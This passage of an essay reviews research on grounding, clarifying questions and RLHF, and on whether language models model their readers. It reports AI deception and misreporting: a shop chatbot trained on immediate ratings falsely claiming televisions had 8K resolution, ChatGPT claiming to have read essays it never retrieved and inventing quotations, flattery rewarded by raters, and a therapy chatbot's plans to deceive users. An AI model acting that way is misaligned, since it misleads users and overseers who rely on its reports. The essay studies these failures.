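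Speakers provide this evidence through grounding acts. A clarifying question checks what someone meant ("The budget?"). A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood ("When does she need it?"). An acknowledgement signals understanding ("Got it"). A language model that seldom uses these acts has to rely on what it can infer from the messages it receives.

### How often models ask and acknowledge

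In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people at the same points in 300 conversations, 100 each from online emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the preceding conversation and told it to write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages.

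On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In one conversation, someone who was leaving for a new job wrote that this had upset their friends at work. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new job, while GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and reassurance.

To test whether tuning was responsible, the team trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, on example answers and then on preference data with DPO. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage and tested each copy on the emotional-support conversations. The table shows how often each act appeared.

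| Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Mistral, supervised fine-tuning | Mistral, then preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't improve grounding and that preference tuning erodes it. In this experiment, however, preference tuning reduced the frequency of only one of the three acts, follow-up questions. Agreement with people about when to use each act, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell for all three, from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgements, for example. It declined fairly steadily as preference training continued, but the confidence intervals for the models before and after training overlap. Human supporters don't agree closely about when to use these acts either, with an average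 kappa of about 0.375.

The Mistral model was also trained on synthetic preferences, from UltraFeedback. The team therefore tested Llama models that other researchers had tuned on human feedback, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. Grounding acts became 7% less frequent on average after PPO and 12.1% less frequent after DPO, and agreement with people fell by about 40% with both methods.

Preference data may be one reason language models ask few questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions raised them from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate. But it still often asked them at different points from people, so the instruction was not an adequate substitute for different training.

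Real conversations show similar problems. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed chats with OpenAI models, taken from the public WildChat collection and from Bing Chat logs. It compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the models, compared with 3% of those to the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their replies, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

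The study's best-known result is that models clarify a third as often as people, based on users asking clarifying questions in 6% of their messages and models in 2%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also did so in only 2%, which weakens the result. The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the language models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Even this comparison is approximate, since the datasets involve somewhat different tasks.

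Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, a user's message signalled a problem 12% of the time at the start of a conversation and 30% of the time when the user's previous message had. Shaikh and colleagues take this as evidence that early failures compound, although some requests may be harder to understand throughout.

### Why a question loses to a guess

The usual explanation is that raters judge one reply at a time. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that a clarifying question is hard to judge this way, because its value depends on what the user says next and how the model uses it. A direct answer looks complete even if it rests on an assumption. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answer a request about "football" by assuming the user means one particular sport.

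Suppose somebody asks who won last year's football final. Of the people who send this message, 60% mean association football and 40% mean American football. Raters give a full answer 1 point if it matches the sport they have in mind and 0 if it doesn't. They give "Which kind of football do you mean?" 0.3 points, because it is sensible but doesn't answer their question. Guessing association football therefore earns 0.6 points on average, twice as much as asking.

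Now suppose the raters answer the question, see the model's next reply and then score the whole exchange. Once the raters have specified the sport, the model names the right winner 95% of the time, and they deduct 0.1 for the extra turn. Asking the question now scores 0.85, which is higher than the 0.6 that guessing still scores.

Scoring two turns instead of one greatly increases how often the model learns to ask for clarification. If the starting model asks half the time and *β* is 0.1, the best policy asks about 5% of the time under the one-turn scores and 92% of the time under the two-turn scores. Asking is worthwhile under the two-turn scores unless at least 85% of users intend the more likely meaning. Under the one-turn scores, it is worthwhile only if fewer than 30% do, which is impossible with only two meanings.

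A one-turn reward favours answers that suit the most common kind of reader. Averaging over raters has a similar result, since it hides minority preferences in the reward model, but in the one-turn case the model could have found out which group the user belonged to.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

If one-turn judgements are the cause, scoring replies by their later effects should make models ask more and better clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, from people's Google searches. For each question, they simulated several users who had typed the same words but expected different answers. A clarifying question scored well if the model's next reply gave many of these users the answer they expected. The researchers broke ties in favour of direct answers to discourage needless questions.

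They trained three small models with DPO on these scores, and trained the same models on scores from a reward model fitted to 3.8 million one-turn comparisons. They measured performance with F1, which is high when a model gives most of the expected answers and few others.

| Training of a model that always asks | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
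| Then one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then scores from the simulated next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead helped all three models, while the ordinary reward model clearly helped only one. Every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the results concern only which question to ask. In a separate experiment, where the models could choose whether to ask, training on two-turn scores raised the share of requests that Llama 2 met with a question from 12% to 56%, and the share for the other two from about 40% to about 60%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanation more directly by training a version on one-turn scores to see whether it would ask less.

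The simulated users also knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but subtler hints could have remained. Asking questions raised Llama 2's score even on unambiguous requests, from about 25 to 38. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that questions help models recover correct answers in general, but a real user who doesn't know the answer might help much less.

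Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead and on longer tasks. Their method simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and gives the reply the average of

task success + engagement − length

over these continuations. Task success depends on the final document, program or solution, a language model judges engagement, and the last term charges for the text that the user has to read and write.

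In a case that closely matches the football example, a user asks for a function that tokenises a text file, or splits it into words. One reply supplies a full program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks which tokeniser the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness favoured the program, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the questions because the conversations that followed them ended in a correct program.

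On average, the trained Llama 3.1 model scored 18.5% higher on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity than the better of two baselines. The 18.5% is a relative gain, and the absolute gains were small. For example, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The interactivity gain is partly a result of the reward, which included a judge's rating of engagement. A comparison on document editing tests the explanation better because only the reward differed. Training with rewards that took later turns into account gave better results on task performance, length and interactivity than training with immediate rewards.

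The benefits carried over to real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Some participants complained that the original model, when it was only prompted, not trained, to ask questions, kept asking the same ones.

However, the trained model did not distinguish very well between ambiguous and clear questions. On a different set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. A model with a good estimate of what the user meant would have added fewer needless requests for clarification.

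### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A rater may also judge an answer before anyone knows whether it was useful. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution will be pleased to hear that one is in stock and will rate the conversation highly. If the chatbot was wrong, the customer will find out only when the television arrives, after giving the rating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings depend on the outcome the user expects, and that a chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. Lang and colleagues analysed a related problem with hidden error messages, but in *RLHS* the user lacks information because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

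Their remedy is to collect feedback in hindsight. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the user buys and whether it meets their needs, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making false promises.

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with three products per conversation, in which only the chatbot could see all the products' features. They scored the customer's choice 1 for buying the cheapest product that met the customer's requirement, less for a more expensive suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose but the score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution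 when none of the three did. When trained on ratings given in hindsight, it correctly said that none did.

The team then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots and give ratings from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
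| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so an ordinary rating would not have distinguished them. The training feedback came from Llama 3.1 70B instead of people, and the tasks were simple, with one stated requirement and an easily checked outcome. The study shows how immediate feedback can go wrong but not how often it does in commercial training.

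Under immediate feedback, the chatbot in this shop still had to respond to what the customer wanted, for example by mentioning 8K resolution to the customer who had asked for it. But the reward discouraged it from considering whether the customer would end up with a true belief. A rule of confirming whatever feature the customer mentions would earn nearly as much immediate reward as answers based on a detailed picture of the customer's hopes.

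### What more recent assistants do

Some assistants now seem to ask users for missing information fairly often, but not always at the right time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average, when they may already have acted on a wrong guess.

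These differences show that tuned models needn't behave alike, but not which part of training is responsible. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge the questions themselves. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included questions, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. Across all models, questions that left too much unclear were more common when the task failed.

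Models ask for clarification less often when they can simply answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages lowered this rate further.

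Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, but they did not compare models before and after that training. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may seem to recognize ambiguity partly because they readily say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

More capable systems can have the same problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. When three junior researchers revised their requests after seeing a report, the final request contained information missing from the original in 176 of 203 cases, most often the scope (such as a period or place) or the correct technical term. The team then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4.

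Wen and colleagues found that the reports on the incomplete requests met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before. An automatic citation check would therefore not detect the problem. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and even when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. In effect, the agents replaced the reader's unstated wishes with their own expectations.

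Assistants may also fail to adapt when users try to correct them. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and models worked together on a task, sometimes without a shared view of it. The AI often didn't clarify when its partner asked it to, and often kept its assumptions after a correction. Without a shared view, both sides made less effort to check their understanding, although they had more reason to.

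### Is the fault in RLHF or in how developers collect feedback?

One could object that these problems come from what the feedback measures, not from reinforcement learning itself. CollabLLM and the hindsight experiments both used PPO and DPO, the same algorithms as ordinary preference training, and got better behaviour by changing what the feedback measured. The RLHF objective doesn't require raters to stop reading after one reply. A developer could let them continue the conversation, or ask users a week later whether the advice worked.

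This reply is right about what RLHF could do, and it shows that preference training need not make models inattentive. It is less reassuring about RLHF in practice, because the experiments mostly replaced people with simulated users, whose goals the researchers already knew. CollabLLM, for instance, measures task success by comparing the result with a reference solution. Developers turned to human feedback partly because they have no such reference for most requests. Feedback based on real outcomes would also be slower, scarcer and noisier, because those outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the answer.

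A longer conversation does not guarantee a better judgement either. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its answer. Some answers in both groups broke a requirement the participant had been given, such as a deadline or a budget.

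The people who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking answers and accepted more faulty ones unchanged, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether these effects came from being asked questions or from getting a more personal answer. Either way, if such users supplied the ratings, a model could earn reward by asking questions that make people feel understood, even if it then ignored what they needed.

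Part of the problem predates preference training. Shaikh and his co-authors cite evidence that models already lean toward following instructions before anyone trains them to. Training on example answers may strengthen this tendency, since fewer than 12% of the conversations in the Mistral experiment's supervised data contained a question from the assistant. One-turn ratings then do little to change it.

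### Which kind of reader model the feedback affects

One-turn feedback leaves the model's estimate of what people generally prefer intact and makes the model rely on it more. To guess the most likely meaning of "football", the model has to know what most people mean by it, so rewarding good guesses rewards a good estimate of the average reader.

These findings are more about the information a model gathers than about what it can represent of the reader's mental state. A model that doesn't ask has less evidence about this particular reader, but it may still represent what the evidence supports. The older models that recognised ambiguity without mentioning it are one sign of this, and Kwon's probes had already found wishes that models represented but did not act on. Rewards based on later turns can encourage a model to track several things the reader might mean, but they don't ensure it, because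 a rule such as "ask when the request is short" could earn part of the same reward. The decisions of Zhang's Llama 2 model about when to ask matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often.

Counting questions is an indirect measure of attention to the reader, since a model that understood its reader very well would need to ask fewer. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) more directly judges whether a reply makes sense given what the person who requested the work has seen. An agent that refers to a file its user has never opened fails this test no matter how many questions it asks.

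In the television example, the chatbot's false claim earned its reward by changing what the customer believed. This is relevant to communicative intention, but the claim would have earned the same reward whether or not the chatbot intended to change that belief. Feedback given in hindsight removes the incentive to mislead, and it too can work without the model intending anything.

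## What this means for the claim that models have no model of the reader

Bender and colleagues gave their reasons for the 2021 claim in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

- A language model trains only on linguistic form, meaning strings of text.
- The training never includes sharing thoughts with a listener.
- A system can learn to model a reader's state of mind only by sharing thoughts with a listener.
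- Therefore, a language model has no model of the reader's state of mind.

*Stochastic Parrots* states the point about the listener directly, and the point about form follows from its definition of a language model. It never states the premise about how a system can learn to model a reader, but its conclusion depends on that premise or a similar one. Bender and colleagues also claim that a machine can't share thoughts, however it is trained.

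The argument rests on an account of meaning from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as any observable piece of language, whether ink, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

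Bender and Koller argue that listeners understand a speaker by combining the conventional meaning of the words with what they know about the situation and their guesses about the speaker's state of mind. In one of their examples, from Herbert Clark, someone advises a host never to ask "two China trips" to the same party, and the listener has to work out that a China trip here is a person who has recently been to China. On this account, a chatbot that understood a user's message would already have some model of the user.

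Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar message, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They argue that even the octopus's successful replies make sense only because A assumes that B wrote them and meant something by them.

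The octopus overhears people sharing their thoughts with listeners, and in a way so does a network trained on web pages, which include many interviews and arguments. The premise about the listener must therefore mean that the learner itself never takes part in the conversation. Bender and Koller cite studies of children to argue that taking part matters. In one, toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. In another, infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio.

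Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, make a similar case. A child who hears "bear gone" as a favourite toy disappears can guess what the speaker means from the situation, and later use that guess to find patterns in the words. This research is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about a language model, which trains on far more words than any child hears and so may not need help from the situation.

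### Which premise human feedback changes

RLHF mainly affects the premise about the listener. A rater reads the model's answer and responds to it, and the response affects training. The model therefore had a reader during training, although whether it shared a thought with that reader is disputed.

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover a system that also learns from people's reactions, because they define a language model as one trained only to predict strings. They mention dialogues labelled by whether the communication succeeded, and signals such as a listener's eye gaze or stress, as data that could help a system learn meaning. A rater's ranking or a thumbs-up is a crude label of this kind.

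"Climbing towards NLU" allows that a system can learn meaning from additional data, but only to the extent that the data represents communicative intent. InstructGPT's rankings can't have represented much of what anyone was thinking. A rater who ranks nine answers, with ties allowed, has about 7.1 million possible rankings to choose from, so each ranking carries at most 23 bits of information. Even if all of the roughly 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, together they would have carried less than 100 kilobytes, about as much as a 16,000-word text file. That is the most the rankings could have added to what the networks had already learned from text. A small signal can still have a large effect if it changes which of its existing abilities a network uses.

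The signal also reaches the policy indirectly, as a score from the reward model. In the thought experiment, this is like people on a ship comparing the octopus's replies to A while a machine learns to imitate their verdicts. If the people liked encouragement, the octopus would say "Cool idea, great job!" more often. If they understood catapults and thought carefully about what A needed, vague praise would score poorly, and the octopus would have a reason to use anything it had worked out about her problem. Either way, the feedback would not come from A, and the octopus would never find out whether her catapult worked.

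Bender repeated the argument about form after ChatGPT's release, in slides for *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, a course she taught at the University of Washington in May 2023. According to the slides, learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that the learner can form and test hypotheses about what speakers intend to communicate. RLHF allows a limited kind of test, since the policy produces an answer and receives a score. But the score reflects how much people would like the answer, not whether the policy correctly guessed what the user meant. An answer based on a correct guess could get the same score as a bland one that suits everyone.

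The slides also recommend building datasets that ground language in reality or interaction, so that models do not have to learn from form alone. By that standard, the more interaction a tuned model's feedback contains, the less the argument applies to it. InstructGPT's feedback contained very little interaction because each episode consisted of a single answer.

Margaret Mitchell, another author of *Stochastic Parrots*, has since limited the label. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an online essay on seven claims people make with the phrase, she does not count whole AI systems as stochastic parrots in a later blog post. In a passage quoted in the comments below the essay, she explains parroting in terms of learning to predict the next piece of text. Another commenter thinks it was correct to describe models trained on text alone as predicting only the next token, but that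 this description no longer applies after further training.

Human feedback removes one reason to think that models lack a model of the reader. This doesn't show that they have one, because an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion.

The unstated premise, that only a listener can teach a system to model readers, has a more serious problem. Kwon's probes showed that two base models distinguished senders who wanted praise from senders who wanted criticism. If networks can learn this from text prediction, they can learn something about a reader without a listener. This objection to the 2021 argument does not depend on RLHF.

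Bender and Koller accept that BERT, an earlier language model, had probably learned something about meaning, but they call it an incomplete reflection of actual meaning. They could say the same of Kwon's base models, which may be unable to connect the word "birdhouse" to any actual birdhouse. But representing the reader's state doesn't require that connection. A pattern of activity that reliably changes with what the sender wants can represent the sender's wish without it.

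### Replies about what else models train on

In *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) agrees that training on text alone gives a network no access to communicative intent, but argues that ChatGPT's training added instructions, program code and RLHF. When annotators write "please summarize this text", followed by a text and its summary, they consistently pair the word "summarize" with the task. Goldberg thinks this loosely connects the word to something outside the text and helps the network learn what users want when they ask for a summary.

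Web pages contain summaries too, so a network might learn this without annotators. Goldberg replies that direct instruction makes it easier. He compares it to telling a child "this is a dog" instead of leaving the child to overhear people talking about dogs. Commented code gives the network another connection, because the comment describes what the programmer wants and the code carries it out.

He considers RLHF the least interesting of the three additions, but he describes it as the model learning by watching two people converse, one playing the user and the other the AI. This is supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. It leaves out the comparisons and the reward model, the parts of RLHF that bring in a listener's response, so his low opinion of RLHF gives little reason to think that such responses don't matter.

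Goldberg later told readers that he believed the grounding was partial but couldn't estimate its extent. One reader was at least half convinced that a model could ground words for operations on text, such as "summarise", but asked whether the same method would work for "chair" or "dog". That question matters less for a model of the reader, because what a user wants done to a text is a fact about the user.

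Other critics of the 2021 argument point to images. In the blog post *polly wants a better argument*, segyges argues that the premise about form is out of date because every major frontier model since at least GPT-4 has trained on more than text. Photographs paired with descriptions can connect words to things, as Bender and Koller allow. But a photograph doesn't react to what a model writes about it, so training on images doesn't supply the missing listener.

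Human feedback might also connect words to the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that it can, even for a network without images or a body. They draw on theories in which what an internal state represents depends partly on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because that is what made hearts useful in the past. Similarly, if raters reward accurate answers about Madrid, and training strengthens the internal states that make those answers accurate, those states acquire the function of tracking facts about Madrid.

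Raters reward answers that look accurate to them, which is a difficulty for this view. When they can't check the facts, training may strengthen whatever internal states help produce convincing answers, and the same theories would then assign those states a different function. The argument is also about connecting words to the world, which is different from modelling a reader. By similar reasoning, feedback could give an internal state the function of tracking a reader's beliefs, but only if raters had rewarded answers for taking those beliefs into account.

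The journalist Kelsey Piper objects more generally to calling language models "stochastic parrots" in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She asked GPT-2, which was trained only on text prediction, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. Piper argues that people coined the term for models at this stage, and that companies now also train models to follow instructions and give answers that satisfy users. She thinks it is far more accurate to call today's models machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will approve of most.

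A reader replied that all these models still predict the next token, because later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all their information comes from the base model. Both sides are partly right. A tuned model still generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, but RLHF adapts those probabilities to the reward, so they no longer estimate how a web document would continue.

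The reader has a stronger case about where the abilities come from. Piper writes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after text prediction, but a better prompt alone made untuned GPT-3 considerably more useful to InstructGPT's raters. Piper admits that GPT-2 is very weak, so it is a poor guide to what text prediction can achieve. She also describes tuned models in terms of approval, and a model could learn what its creators generally approve of without learning much about the person it is answering.

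### How much of the claim survives

RLHF involves a general estimate of human preferences, since the reward model is one by design. This does not refute Bender and colleagues, because they wrote about the reader's state of mind.

If the claim means that models don't represent the reader's state at all, it is probably too strong. Kwon's results are direct evidence against it, at least for users' wishes. Because the results include base models, they count against the 2021 conclusion but don't show that RLHF produced these representations.

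Saying that models don't have such representations is also different from saying that they can't. Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, disagreed with much of *Stochastic Parrots* but accepted that language models did not "yet" represent the other person's state of mind, which leaves open that later models might. Bender and Koller claimed that no amount of text could ever be enough for a model to learn meaning. The evidence from base models is a greater challenge to a claim of that kind, because a single clear counterexample would refute it.

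### Meaningful text without a model of the reader

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) separate the question of whether a chatbot's text means anything from the question of whether the chatbot models its reader. The two are easy to confuse because Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent. Stone and Stojnić argue that if a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain," the output is a true English sentence with its ordinary meaning. They leave aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means anything by it.

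Stone and Stojnić trace the opposing view to Grice and others who hold that meaningful language requires an appropriate intention to communicate. If that is right and chatbots have no such intentions, their output is meaningless. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by revising the concepts of intention and content to cover machines. Stone and Stojnić think a good theory of human language already covers chatbots, because it rests on social conventions and on the mechanical side of how people produce language.

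People sometimes say something other than what they have in mind. A host who says "Tuesday" when she is thinking of Thursday has still invited her guests for Tuesday. On this view, meaning requires so little that a chatbot's words can have it even if the chatbot has no mind, intentions or understanding of the user's mental states.

Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT wrote that it would read them as an editor would, and called one of them "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it had read every word, and it quoted lines that it claimed had stuck with it. She had not written those lines, and ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays.

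Anyone who calls these replies false or flattering has to take the words in their ordinary sense. Stone and Stojnić make this point about sycophancy, arguing that nobody can tell whether a text agrees with the user's beliefs without knowing what the text means. But the replies don't show that ChatGPT had a detailed model of Guinzburg, because most writers who share an essay would like to hear that it is stunning.

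Whether a text has meaning and whether its source has a model of the reader are therefore separate questions. A railway timetable has meaning but contains no model of anyone, and a network could represent exactly what a user wants and still output gibberish. Underwood also separates the questions, noting that historians often look for a literary work's meaning more in its connections to books from a century earlier or later than in what the author consciously planned.

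If Stone and Stojnić are right, the fact that chatbots give meaningful answers is not evidence that they model their readers, though the view isn't evidence that they don't. On their view, someone who doubts that chatbots understand their users can still call a chatbot's answer true, false or misleading.

### Grice's condition and what RLHF rewards

Communicative intention demands more than meaningful output. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

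- to produce some response in her audience, such as a belief,
- her audience to recognise that she intends this, and
- this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding.

The dinner guest who remarks that it is getting late meets all three parts. Someone who leaves a wet umbrella where a colleague will notice it, so that the colleague concludes it is raining, meets only the first, because she doesn't need the colleague to realise that she wanted him to conclude this.

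RLHF rewards answers for their estimated effect on a rater, which is somewhat like producing a response in an audience. But it does not reward the policy for getting the rater to recognise an intention. Some behaviour it can reward, such as flattery, works better when people don't recognise it. The chatbot that falsely promised an 8K television got its good rating because the customer believed the promise. Even if these systems did intend to change what people thought, such behaviour would be manipulation and not communication in Grice's sense.

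Clarifying questions are closer to Grice's account. A user can give a useful answer to "Which kind of football do you mean?" because they recognise what the question is for. Training methods that reward replies for their effects on later turns therefore favour behaviour that fits his account better, although a policy could learn when to ask such questions without intending anything.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make a limited case that language models can have something analogous to communicative intentions. A prompt can give a model an aim, as when researchers told models to persuade people of a political position. The model can choose its words to suit that aim over several turns. This resembles the first part of Grice's condition, but the aim comes from whoever wrote the prompt.

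Behaviour alone can't establish an intention, however well it fits one. Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds conversations by looking up answers that a large team wrote in advance, so it could ask perfect clarifying questions without intending anything by them. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the null hypothesis that a language model is just a Blockhead and looking for evidence to refute it, much as animal psychologists first try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning. They conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can flexibly combine patterns from their training data into something new. This ability is still well short of what Grice's condition requires.

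The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urges caution about describing language models in the terms people use for one another. Beuls and Van Eecke cite him when they warn that conclusions about what a model must have "known" or "thought" can become speculative and impossible to test. They recommend staying aware of how the models are built, what they do and how they do it. This advice applies to the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, because its written plans to deceive users may only have been justifications for behavior that training had rewarded.

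Some versions of the 2021 claim don't depend on evidence about models. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* describes one in which using language properly requires being answerable for what one says. The footnote about accountability in *Stochastic Parrots* suggests a similar view. Better feedback can't make a model accountable, because accountability depends partly on how society treats the model and the company behind it.

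The claim has held up better when it means that models lack communicative intention than when it means that they represent nothing about their readers. The research on RLHF includes systems that influence people and systems that ask them useful questions, but none that clearly intends its reader to recognise what it is trying to do.

### Two arguments that go too far

The fact that RLHF optimises a language model for people does not show that the model understands them, because a product can be very well adapted to people without containing any model of them. A bakery might adjust a biscuit recipe over hundreds of tastings until most customers liked the result. The final amounts of butter and sugar would carry information about customers' tastes, much like a general preference estimate, but they would not change depending on who was eating the biscuit.

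Unlike a recipe, a policy can respond differently to each person, so it could learn to adapt to individuals. Whether it does depends on whether the feedback rewards adapting and whether a simpler rule would get as much reward. The bakery does have one advantage over the policy, because real customers taste every version, whereas the policy trains on a reward model's imperfect scores. Nguyen's imagined listener doesn't support the argument, since his derivation works for any reward.

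A language model trained to predict text can still model people. Predicting what an angry customer will write next is easier for a system that has worked out what the customer is angry about. The argument that a language model can't model anyone because it only predicts text confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) calls this kind of mistake a confusion of levels. People model one another even though, the essay argues, they predict the next piece of sensory data in the same sense that an AI predicts the next token.

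Bender and Koller's own reasoning raises a problem for this argument. They point out that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would need infinitely many replies if it relied on memorising them. A real network can store only finitely many. If it keeps responding well to new messages, it must be using something more general, although that could still be a fairly shallow rule.

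Predictions about what text-trained models would never do have also held up poorly. According to a commenter on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". By 2023, GPT-4 handled the bear emergency much better than GPT-2, according to a question from Bender's course reproduced in her slides. GPT-4 is not a clean counterexample, because its training included human feedback as well as text prediction.

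The comparison with human brains also has limits. If brains both predict and model other minds, prediction doesn't rule out modelling minds, but a particular network may still predict without modelling them. Memorised replies, shallow rules and a real estimate of what the user wants can all improve a network's predictions, so we can't tell which of these it uses just from the fact that it predicts text.
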